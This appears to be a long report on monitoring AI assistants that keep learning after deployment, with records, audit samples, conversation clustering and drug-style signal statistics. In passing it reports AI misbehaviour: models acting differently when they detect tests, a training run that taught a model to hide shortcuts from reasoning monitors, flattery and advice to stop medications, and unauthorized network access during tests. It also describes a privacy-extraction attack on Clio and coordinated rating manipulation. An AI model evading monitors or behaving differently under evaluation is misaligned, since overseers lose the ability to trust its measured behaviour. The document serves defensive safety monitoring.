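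Many organizations seem to lack these records and baselines. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, collects problems that practitioners report. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, attended by 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and one asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" Participants also wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. They lacked examples with known right answers to check outputs against, and their logs were scattered across many machines.

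The NIST report lists problems without measuring how common they are or testing any remedies. Its literature review stops in June 2025, before Cursor described its update loops. Participants asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect drift monitoring, but the report leaves this open.

### Linking each checkpoint to its feedback

The developer first needs a record that connects every checkpoint with the feedback used to train it. For each update, the record should contain the starting checkpoint, the ratings used, the formula that turned them into rewards, and the test results. It should also list the examples the developer discarded, and why, because a record of only the examples used would not have included the cause of Composer's broken tool calls.

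Suppose that on day 60 the developer of the invented assistant discovers 40 accounts working together. According to the record, they submitted their first ratings on day 41, so the checkpoint trained on day 40's ratings is the last one they can't have influenced. Without the record, the developer would have to guess how far back to go.

This only works if the developer also saves where each rating came from.

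| Saved with each rating | Question it helps to answer later |
|---|---|
| Account, under a code instead of a name | Do a few people supply many of the ratings? |
| Age of the account on that day | Did a crowd of new accounts arrive before the change? |
| Time of the rating | Did ratings on one subject come in a burst? |
| Checkpoint that wrote the answer | Which version did the user like or dislike? |

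Nobody would notice 20 manipulated ratings a day in a chart of all ratings, but if they came from week-old accounts, they would stand out in a list of ratings for answers about stopping a medicine. The developer has to save the account's age with each rating, because the creation date may disappear if the user deletes the account. An attacker who is willing to wait can use old accounts, though, so finding no new ones is only weak evidence that the ratings are genuine.

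It is easy to record the wrong checkpoint, because two versions may be in use at once during a rollout, and a user may rate an answer a day later, when the model may have changed. The record therefore has to identify the version that produced the answer, which may differ from the one on the release schedule.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to have no internet connection, but a misconfiguration gave them one. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some of the tests with internet access. In August, staff found those transcripts and, among them, an incident from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses,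 and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. They found no further incidents as severe.

They could do this only because Anthropic still had transcripts from seven months earlier. These came mostly from its own testing and training, where customer privacy is much less of an obstacle than it would be with a public assistant's conversations.

The record takes up little space. The invented assistant receives 20,000 ratings a day, or 7.3 million a year, and at 1,000 bytes each, a year's ratings would fit on a phone. The main difficulties are the engineering work needed to make every part of the training system write to the record, and the risk to users' privacy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that regulators could require detailed logs of what a model learned after release. A list of inputs can't show what the model learned from them. It helps the developer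 narrow down which inputs might have caused a change, but the developer still needs an experiment to find out what a particular group of ratings did to the model.

### Freezing a reference model

The developer can give the frozen reference model and the current version the same conversations to check whether the assistant has changed or its users have. The Oxford post also proposes "drift bounds", under which a system that moves too far from its tested state would automatically go through evaluation again. Measuring that drift requires a fixed starting point, so the reference model should be the checkpoint that went through the full safety tests.

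Along with the weights, the developer needs to save the assistant's system prompt, the documents it can search, the software that runs it and the settings that control how randomly it picks words, because its answers depend on all of these. OpenAI, for example, limited the damage from the GPT-4o update by changing the system prompt alone, before it had replaced the model.

A developer can store one copy of a model cheaply, but storing every checkpoint is expensive. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At Cursor's pace of about 1,750 checkpoints a year, keeping every one would take 3,500 terabytes. A developer might reasonably keep all the recent checkpoints and only one a week from earlier months, as long as it never deletes the reference model.

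Keeping the reference model running is more work, because hardware and software change. Engineers should regularly give it the same few hundred prompts to check that its behavior hasn't changed. It will also become outdated. If a regulator withdraws a drug, for example, the reference model will go on recommending it. Its answers show what the assistant used to do, which may no longer be right. The developer can add a newer reference model after another full round of safety tests, but should keep the first. Otherwise, each replacement will hide any slow decline that came before it.

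### A fixed test and a random sample

The rate of a harm depends on how often users ask each kind of question, P(x), and how often the model answers it badly, h(x). A fixed test set holds the questions constant, so a change in the score reflects a change in h(x), apart from chance. But it covers only the questions someone thought to include. An audit sample of real conversations reflects both P(x) and h(x), and includes questions nobody expected.

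For the invented assistant, doctors and pharmacists might write several hundred questions about different medicines, including some from users who feel well and badly want permission to stop taking theirs. This would mainly take the specialists' time, and they will have to revise the questions whenever medical advice changes. It is worth keeping some of the questions out of release decisions, because choosing the checkpoints that pass a test, hundreds of times a year, is a weak form of training on that test.

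A more serious problem is that models now often suspect they are being tested. In an experiment its author calls very tentative, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

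In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 43% of the audit transcripts in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 as ones in which awareness of a test affected a real choice. The range for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

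Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

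If a continually learning system gets better at recognizing a fixed test, its score can improve while it treats real users no better, or worse. Auditing a random sample of real conversations avoids this problem, as long as the developer makes sure that nothing in the model's context reveals which conversations are in the sample.

Software should decide whether to include each conversation in the sample when it starts, before anyone knows what it will contain or whether the user will rate it. Ratings and complaints can't replace this sample, because people choose whether to give them. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that automated surveys may get replies only from unhappy users. By contrast, thumbs-up ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery of users.

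Suppose the invented assistant's developer sets aside 1% of conversations, or 10,000 a day. Training loses only about 200 of the 20,000 daily ratings. But at two minutes per conversation, reading them all would take 333 hours a day, the work of about 42 full-time reviewers. In practice, software would screen the sample and people would read part of it. At the baseline rate, the whole sample would contain one case of the harmful advice every ten days, so it is a slow way to measure this harm. Its main advantage is that reviewers can go back to it. If someone thinks of a new harm in June, or software that groups similar conversations finds one, reviewers can check the sample to see whether the assistant was already causing it in March.

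### Keeping monitoring data out of training

Training on harmful answers that reviewers find in the audit sample can make the measured rate of harm unreliable. Developers may want to use these answers because they show mistakes that need correcting and an expert has already labeled them. But once training penalizes whatever reviewers catch, the model can improve its reward either by no longer giving the harmful advice or by wording it so that reviewers don't catch it. For example, the assistant might stop writing "you can stop taking it" and start writing that many people manage perfectly well without it. The measured rate would then fall just as it would if the assistant had stopped giving the advice.

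Google found this kind of effect after a mistake in a training run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts (tricks that earn a high score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Models write this text before they answer, and monitors often read it for signs of bad behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report at some length.

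Over the run, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty led the model to mention them less.

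If we treat those signs as a count of shortcuts, the change is larger than the percentages show. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. This was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, so the exact figures may not apply to a large assistant.

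Training on a monitor's verdicts can also appear to work at first. In March 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that a weaker model could read a stronger model's reasoning and detect when it was cheating. It also reported that adding such a monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved models when training optimized only lightly against the monitor. A system that trains every day is unlikely to stay within that limit, because each update adds more optimization.

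To avoid accidentally training on audit data, the developer can store it separately, deny the training system permission to read it, and have software compare the audit and training conversations before each update. The developer can also plant a unique, made-up phrase in the audit files. If a later checkpoint can complete that phrase, the files have leaked into training.

This separation means the developer gives up some excellent training examples. It can still act on what reviewers find, for instance by having doctors write new examples of the same mistake. The audit still influences training through the developer's choices, so the separation isn't perfect, but the model no longer trains directly on the reviewers' verdicts.

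### Writing down what counts as harm

Before reviewers start counting a harm such as "advice to stop a prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor", they need written rules, with examples, for what counts. Without them, two reviewers may disagree about an answer that only mentions that many people stop on their own, or about a user who claims that a doctor has already agreed. The rules also need to cover cases where such advice is good, such as telling someone whose face swells up after the first tablet to stop taking the medicine and call an ambulance.

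Small disagreements between reviewers can greatly distort the measured rate of a rare harm. If reviewers wrongly flag 1 in 100,000 harmless conversations, they add 10 false cases per million and double the apparent baseline rate. If a new team later wrongly flags 1.5 in 100,000, the measured rate rises by another 5 per million. That equals the whole rise in the invented example, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

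The developer can detect shifts in how reviewers judge conversations by keeping a few hundred conversations with agreed verdicts and mixing them into the reviewers' work every month. If an AI model does the judging, the developer should freeze that model too, because an update to the judge can look like a change in the assistant.

The definition also needs severity levels. For the invented assistant, the lowest might cover hay fever tablets, the middle blood pressure medicines, and the highest insulin for type 1 diabetes or epilepsy drugs, which can be deadly to stop suddenly. A single count would not show that the most dangerous cases had risen from 1 to 5 per million if the total stayed at 10, as it could. It also helps to decide in advance what staff must do at each level. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan is when someone detects an anomaly.

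Writing all this takes perhaps a few days of work by doctors, lawyers and engineers, and they will still get some of it wrong. When they revise a definition, reviewers should also apply the new version to old conversations in the audit sample, so that the figures from before and after the revision are comparable.

### Measuring what is normal

The baseline period has to be long enough to show how the harm varies within a week. Suppose the invented assistant gives the harmful advice 8.4 times on each weekday and 14 times on each weekend day, when most doctors' offices are closed. The average is

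(5 × 8.4 + 2 × 14) / 7 = 10 a day.

A developer who compared Sunday with Friday would see a 67% rise although nothing had changed, while the real rise in the example is only 50%.

A baseline needs at least two weeks of data to show whether a weekly pattern repeats, and four weeks is safer. Even if the developer found every one of the roughly 280 cases in four weeks, chance alone would typically move the total by about 17, or 6%. Four weeks is also too short to show seasonal changes.

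Ideally, the developer doesn't update the model during the baseline period, because otherwise the effects of the first updates would count as normal. This is probably the biggest sacrifice on the list. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, a four-week pause would mean skipping about 134 updates, which a company with competitors won't want to do.

The alternative is to start updating right away but keep a small random group of users on the reference model. This works well for common problems such as flattery. But if the group has 1% of the conversations, the harmful medical advice will appear in them only once every ten days. For a harm this rare and serious, the pause seems worth it.

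Calling the baseline normal doesn't make it acceptable, of course, and the developer should be trying to reduce it even if it never rises.

### Privacy limits what developers can keep

Keeping all these records longer makes them more useful, but also more dangerous to users. People tell an assistant about their illnesses, and a leaked database of who asked about which medicine could seriously harm them. Replacing names with codes doesn't remove this risk. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of activity can help others identify a user even when the identifier itself reveals nothing.

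If the invented assistant's developer deletes conversations after 30 days, a four-week baseline starts to disappear about two days after it is complete. If the developer keeps only the verdicts, reviewers can never apply a revised definition to the old conversations. A reasonable compromise is to delete most conversations quickly but keep the audit sample longer, with personal details removed and access limited to a few people. With a 1% sample, the developer would keep 3.65 million conversations a year instead of 365 million.

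An audit sample that excludes users who opt out of review can miss a rise in harm among them. Suppose these users account for half of the invented assistant's conversations, and the harm occurs at a rate of 12 per million among them and 8 per million among other users, for an overall rate of 10. If the rate among users who opt out then rises to 22 while the other rate stays at 8, the overall rate rises to 15, but the audit sample shows no change.

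A sample that excludes users who opt out could miss harms that mostly affect them. People with sensitive medical questions have more reason to opt out, and more than half of Cursor's users had privacy mode switched on. Sampling more of the remaining users wouldn't fix this. The developer could ask for permission to review conversations for safety separately from permission to train on them, because some people who object to training might accept the review. It should also publish what share of conversations the sample can't cover.

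Summaries are a popular compromise because staff can study them without reading individual conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, describes how Anthropic's Clio produces them. Clio removes personal details, groups similar conversations, filters the groups, summarizes each one and has a language model check the summary for leaks.

Summaries of conversations can leak personal information. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other identifying text in 3,000 artificial conversations, then had software summarize groups of them by quoting examples. Of the 52 groups that contained planted text, 50 had summaries that leaked some of it. Mehta then published summaries only for groups of at least 25 conversations and had software delete anything that looked like an identifier. The leaks stopped,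 but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32.

The result of zero somewhat overstates how well the software works, because it was set to look for patterns like those in the planted text. Real users also reveal who they are in ways that no pattern will catch, for example by describing their job and town.

A minimum group size also makes rare harms harder to find. At 10 cases a day, a group containing only the harmful medical advice would need three days to reach 25 conversations, even if the software processed every conversation. With a 1% sample, it would need 250 days. The developer can set a lower minimum for a few trusted reviewers than for published summaries, but those reviewers will then see more of what users meant to keep private.

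## Finding harms that nobody listed in advance

A developer can't count a harm, or build software to detect it, until somebody recognizes it as a harm. Suppose nobody at the company behind the invented assistant has considered that it might advise users to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The fixed test then has no questions about such advice, and the audit reviewers have no rule that covers it. The company could still discover the advice by looking for patterns across many conversations, studying how users react, or collecting reports from people who notice something wrong.

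### Grouping similar conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. A small language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Each answer is a "facet" of the conversation. Ordinary software computes the simpler facets, such as the number of messages.
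2. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups, or clusters. It starts with k center points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
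5. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then checks the remaining summaries and removes any that still contain private information.
6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that staff can start from a broad category such as writing and work down to specific ones.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that this cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. At that rate, the invented assistant's developer could process a full day of conversations for about $490.

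To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about concerning subjects, such as dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures, perhaps partly because Claude was reluctant to write realistic examples. Staff checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. In a typical cluster, about 3% of the conversations didn't clearly belong.

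In Anthropic's own tests of Clio's privacy steps, about 10% of raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* later showed that an attacker could extract medical details from a local copy of Clio by planting specially written conversations. Anthropic responded that it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access.

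Clio has worked best so far at finding misuse by groups of accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts because of the cluster, found a coordinated operation and removed it. Another cluster contained sexual role-play from many accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt structure. A third investigation found accounts reselling access to Claude. People who use many accounts to manipulate an assistant's feedback might leave a similar pattern if their prompts resemble one another.

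For safety investigations like these, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorized staff trace results to individual accounts.

Clio has also exposed gaps in Anthropic's existing safety filters. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters that scored high but that the filters rarely flagged. They found that the filters often missed sexually explicit material when users asked for it to be translated.

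### Why clusters can hide a bad answer

Clio's standard question is about what the user wants, but the harmful medical advice is in the assistant's replies. For the invented assistant, Clio would probably produce a cluster about stopping medicines, with about 1,000 conversations a day, 10 of which contain harmful answers. If the model that writes the summary reads 50 of them, there is a 60% chance that none of the 50 contains a harmful answer. Even if one does, the model has been instructed to describe what the conversations have in common. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviors, even very serious ones.

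The developer can improve the odds by asking a different question, such as "What, if anything, might a specialist object to in the assistant's answer?" The harmful conversations would then get similar answers and could form their own cluster. It's best not to list known harms in the question. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) describes a system in which a language model summarizes signs of error in a dialogue without seeing definitions of known error types. The researchers left the definitions out so that the system wouldn't learn shortcuts for spotting those types and become worse at finding new ones.

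Answers about the assistant's behavior are less reliable than answers about a conversation's topic. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers used Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights. Some of their questions worked well on a public set of conversations but produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which includes guidance for those researchers, warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one in every conversation. The question therefore needs a "nothing notable" option. Cluster descriptions also tend to exaggerate. For example, a correct answer given without caveats may appear under "overconfidence." The 2024 accuracy figures apply only to topics, not to judgments about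 the model's behavior or the user's feelings.

Suppose the model that answers the specialist question raises a false objection in only 1 of every 1,000 conversations. The developer of the invented assistant would get 1,000 false objections a day and at most 10 real ones. Clustering the objections helps only if the real ones resemble each other more than they resemble the false ones.

A growing cluster isn't good evidence of a growing harm. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster could easily grow from 10 conversations to 15 even if the assistant hasn't changed. Outsiders could also plant conversations to make a topic look bigger than it is. Anthropic considers such planting impractical in its research program, partly because outsiders don't know which period it will sample. A developer that searched for new harms every day would lose that protection.

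### Conversations in which the user's mood gets worse

Users often react to a bad answer even if they can't say what was wrong with it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these reactions. AI judges, which are language models that reason before answering, search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then assess whether ChatGPT caused this, and support the diagnosis with quotations. Software groups the diagnoses to reveal common problems. The search covers only conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

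In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking for confirmation or suggesting a backup, and the user reported losing everything. It would have been hard to see that ChatGPT had guessed wrong until the user replied. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and deliver at stated times, although it couldn't do either, and the user waited for hours. In a third, it ended eight messages in a row by offering to do the next step instead of doing it, which became maddening through repetition, though a single offer would have been harmless.

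Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Without being told what to look for, the judges also found known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o but making fewer untrue statements. On a test set labeled by human experts, GPT-5 was a better judge than the older o3, and o3 was better than o1, so this method will probably improve as models do.

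Even if conversations in which the mood gets worse are twice as likely to contain a violation, many violations can still occur in the other conversations. Suppose the mood gets worse in 100 of every 1,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Judges who examined only those 100 would find at most 2 violations and miss the 9 in the other 900. Sheahan reports only the ratio, so the real numbers could be quite different.

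### Harms that please the user

Like ratings, mood can be a poor guide to which conversations the judges should examine. They would never examine one in which a user was glad to hear that they could stop their tablets, but they may spend time on a good answer that annoyed a user by telling them to see a doctor first.

Some early evidence supports this pattern. In Anthropic's pilot, the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford found that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back more where it refused or disagreed. These are correlations, and they depend on Claude's judgment of how people felt. But they fit what happened with GPT-4o, whose flattery many users enjoyed.

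One of Sheahan's examples was nearly missed for a related reason. A user asked ChatGPT to polish a message pleading with someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT cautioned against asking for money, then wrote the message. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", the judges examined the conversation only because they took the distressed tone of the pleas as a sign of the user's own mood.

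The problem probably gets worse in a system that keeps learning from its users. Sheahan says OpenAI's method doesn't treat users' mood as a training target. But the invented assistant trains on ratings, which partly reflect mood. If the judges find fewer problems over time, the assistant may only have become more agreeable.

A simple improvement would be to have the same judges read some random conversations and some in which the user became noticeably happier. Sheahan reports that judges sometimes identified problems that users apparently hadn't noticed, so judges don't always need a complaint to find a problem. But they need to know enough about medicine to recognize bad advice even when the user is grateful for it.

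### Reports from people who see the consequences

Reports from users, their families and their doctors are the best chance of finding harms that appear after the conversation has ended. For example, a doctor who asks why a patient's blood pressure has risen sharply may learn that an AI assistant told the patient to stop taking their tablets.

The harm in the invented example has a real precedent. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) recount that after the GPT-4o update of April 2025, people complained online that ChatGPT was encouraging users to stop taking their medications. They argue that OpenAI needed these complaints to notice the problem. The complaints spread because ChatGPT's flattery affected almost everyone and the examples were often funny or outrageous. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives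 who had developed severe delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines, but Dai and colleagues found no comparably decisive response from OpenAI. They suggest this was partly because individual stories don't reveal a pattern as clearly as thousands of shared posts do. Advice that harms 15 people in a million and isn't funny would probably attract even less attention.

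Organizations can collect reports more systematically. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that gathered clinicians' comments about an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical appointments. Grouping the comments can show, for instance, that the scribe tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule. The hospital system doesn't control the program, but it can warn its staff and report the problem to the company that makes it.

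Recording who was affected also helps. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, soon after COVID-19 vaccinations began. Researchers later analyzed the reports in VAERS, the US database of vaccine side effects, and found that the raised risk appeared to be limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by group from the start would have shown this sooner. For an assistant, the equivalent might be to record the medicine, the language and the user's approximate age.

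### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a drug or how many harms went unreported, so they compare the reports they receive about different drugs. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which *A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods* credits to Evans and colleagues, shows whether a harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs. An AI developer can compare new checkpoints with earlier ones in the same way.

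In a hypothetical example, 12 of the 400 reports about new checkpoints mention the harmful medical advice, compared with 30 of the 4,000 reports about earlier checkpoints.

| | Reports naming the harm | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New checkpoints | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
| Earlier checkpoints | c = 30 | d = 3,970 | 4,000 |

The ratio is

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (12/400) / (30/4,000) = 3% / 0.75% = 4.

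*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* describes the usual screen, under which a signal needs a PRR of at least 2, a chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 cases. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from those expected if both sets of reports had the same mix of complaints. Here, 42 of all 4,400 reports name the harm, so we would expect about 3.8 of the 400 new reports to name it, but 12 do. The formula in *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs*, which corrects for small numbers, gives a chi-square of 17.2, and the harm easily passes the screen.

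That study also requires the bottom of the PRR's 95% confidence interval to be above 1. The interval is

PRR × exp(±1.96 × √[1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)]),

which gives 2.1 to 7.8.

The European Medicines Agency and Britain's medicines regulator use the PRR, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. The Netherlands uses the reporting odds ratio, ad/bc, which gives almost the same value for a rare harm (4.1 in this case).

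A chi-square of 4 or more occurs by chance in just under 5% of comparisons, so a developer who screens hundreds of types of complaint will get some false signals. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* applies a statistical correction for the number of comparisons.

The screen can also miss real changes. If the invented assistant's harm rate rises from 10 to 15 per million and people are as likely to report the harm as before, the PRR should rise to only about 1.5. That is below the threshold of 2, so the screen would normally miss the increase however many reports came in. The PRR is better suited to finding a harm that is new or has become several times more common.

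### What a PRR of 4 doesn't show

If the true rate rose by only half, chance is unlikely to explain a PRR of 4, since even the bottom of the interval is above 1.5. A change in who was reporting is a more likely explanation.

Publicity could produce the whole signal even if the assistant had not changed. Suppose the new checkpoints would normally draw 391 reports, 3 of them about the harm, giving a PRR of about 1. If a news story about AI and medicines made affected users four times as likely to complain, 12 of 400 reports would be about the harm, and the PRR would be 4. Nine people from an online forum who agreed to file the same complaint would have the same effect. Dai and colleagues take this kind of gaming seriously and point to review bombing, in which crowds flood a product with hostile reviews.

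Publicity distorts comparisons of reports more for checkpoints than for drugs. Different drugs are on sale at the same time, so a general increase in reporting affects all of them, but checkpoints replace one another, so a news story the week after an update mostly produces reports about the new version. If some users are still on the reference model, the developer can compare the two versions using reports from the same week, although a small group may not produce enough reports.

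Many complaints about an unrelated problem can hide a real signal. If the new checkpoints also had a broken voice feature that drew 2,000 reports, the share naming the medical advice would fall from 12 in 400 to 12 in 2,400, or 0.5%. The PRR would drop to 0.67, even though the same 12 people had reported the harm.

So a high PRR is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of how common the harm is. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that reports can't show the size of a risk without information about how much people use the system. Twelve reports could come from 12 cases or from 1,200. Staff should start by reading the 12 conversations, merging duplicates and checking whether the accounts are connected. If the harm looks real, they can define it and estimate its rate from a random sample.

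### Proposals for AI reporting systems

In *Safe beyond sale* (June 2024), Stein and Dunlop wrote that people reported AI incidents only through voluntary programs, and called on governments to require monitoring and reporting. Later proposals are more specific. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system for reporting adverse events and says its designers must decide which events to cover, what information to collect, who must or may report, and who receives the results.

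Gailmard and colleagues add deadlines, penalties and legal protections to that list. They examined 11 existing reporting systems, most of them for medicine, transport and computer security, and recommend a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting. AI developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, while users and other companies could report anything else. People who report honestly would get some protection from punishment, as pilots do when they use the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Reports would go through existing agencies where possible, so an AI failure in a medical device would be reported to the Food and Drug Administration.

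Dai and colleagues propose that anyone affected by a particular AI system should be able to report a bad experience with it. The organization running the scheme would combine the reports over time and decide in advance what pattern would make it act. They contrast this with existing incident databases and with programs in which people report individual flaws for a company to fix.

| Approach | What it collects | Usefulness for finding an unlisted harm |
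|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Mostly news events involving any AI system | Low, since few entries concern the same system |
| Flaw reporting programs | Individual faults | Moderate, but nobody may look for a pattern |
| Gailmard and colleagues, required reports | Severe events that fit a definition | Low, since somebody must define the event first |
| Gailmard and colleagues, voluntary reports | Less severe or less clearly defined harms | Good, if enough people report |
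| Dai and colleagues | Experiences with one named system | Good, but vulnerable to organized complaints |

The case for keeping required reports narrow is strong, because agencies have few staff and vague rules would bury them in trivial reports. But a rule can't require developers to report a harm that nobody has described. Voluntary reports matter more for new harms, and they work only if someone analyzes them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no wider enforcement resulting from these complaints, although academics have found worrying patterns in them.

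Who runs the reporting system also matters. A developer knows when it updated the model and can act at once, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside organization can create public pressure, but it usually has less information and often runs out of money. To monitor a model that keeps learning, it would at least need the developer to disclose which checkpoint produced each reported answer and how many conversations that checkpoint handled, because users can't supply either.

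## Measuring how often a rare harm occurs

Once reports have shown that the invented assistant sometimes gives the harmful medical advice, its developer needs to know how often this happens. The simplest way is to read random conversations and count the cases. With a harm this rare, the count will usually be zero, so the developer needs to know how common the harm could still be when no cases are found.

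### What a clean sample proves

If the true rate of the harm is p, the chance that reviewers find no case in n random conversations is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

A high rate would make such a clean sample very unlikely, so the developer can rule out any rate that gives it less than a 5% chance, the usual cutoff. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or about 3, so the rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

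Ruling out a rate of 10 cases per million therefore takes 3/0.00001 = 300,000 conversations with no cases. Collecting that many through the invented assistant's audit sample would take 30 days, and reading them at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours. A developer who reads 1,000 conversations and finds no cases has ruled out only rates above 3,000 per million, which for this assistant is 3,000 cases a day.

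Reviewers will probably find no cases in a sample of 300,000 conversations only if the true rate is far below 10 per million. At 5 per million, they would find at least one case 78% of the time. A single case raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 16 per million, so the developer can no longer rule out even the higher rate in the example. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognize every case. If they catch only 90%, the limit becomes 3/(0.9n), and they need about 333,000 conversations to keep it at 10 per million.

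Measuring a rate requires reading many more conversations than ruling one out. A count of k cases typically varies by about √k through chance, so a developer who wants to know the rate to within 10% needs about 100 cases. At the baseline rate, that means reading 10 million conversations, or 1,000 days of the audit sample.

### Why most flags are wrong

A classifier can sort every conversation into harmful or harmless. Suppose the developer has one that flags 90% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and only 0.1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). In a day of 1,000,000 conversations it correctly flags

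10 × 0.9 = 9,

and wrongly flags

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000.

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct, because harmless conversations are so much more common than harmful ones that even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct flags. The classifier is still useful, because a flagged conversation is almost 900 times as likely to be harmful as a random one (about 1 in 112, compared with 1 in 100,000).

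The number of flags is almost useless for measuring how often the harm occurs. When the rate of harm rises from 10 to 15 per million, the classifier produces 4 or 5 more correct flags a day, but the daily number of false flags varies by about 32 by chance alone.

In principle, the developer can subtract the false flags. If f is the share of conversations flagged, s the sensitivity and β the false positive rate, the true rate is

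p = (f − β)/(s − β).

With 1,009 flags per million and β at exactly 0.1%, the estimated harm rate is 10 per million. If the developer had measured β as 0.099%, the estimate would be 21 per million, and with 0.101% it would be below zero. Measuring β that precisely would take about 10,000 false flags, and therefore 10 million conversations confirmed to be harmless.

### Review in two stages

It is better to have people read the conversations the classifier flags. At two minutes each, 1,009 conversations take 34 hours, about a day's work for four reviewers. The reviewers discard the false flags, so the false positive rate affects only their workload. If they find 9 real cases and the classifier catches 90% of real cases, the corrected count is 9/0.9 = 10.

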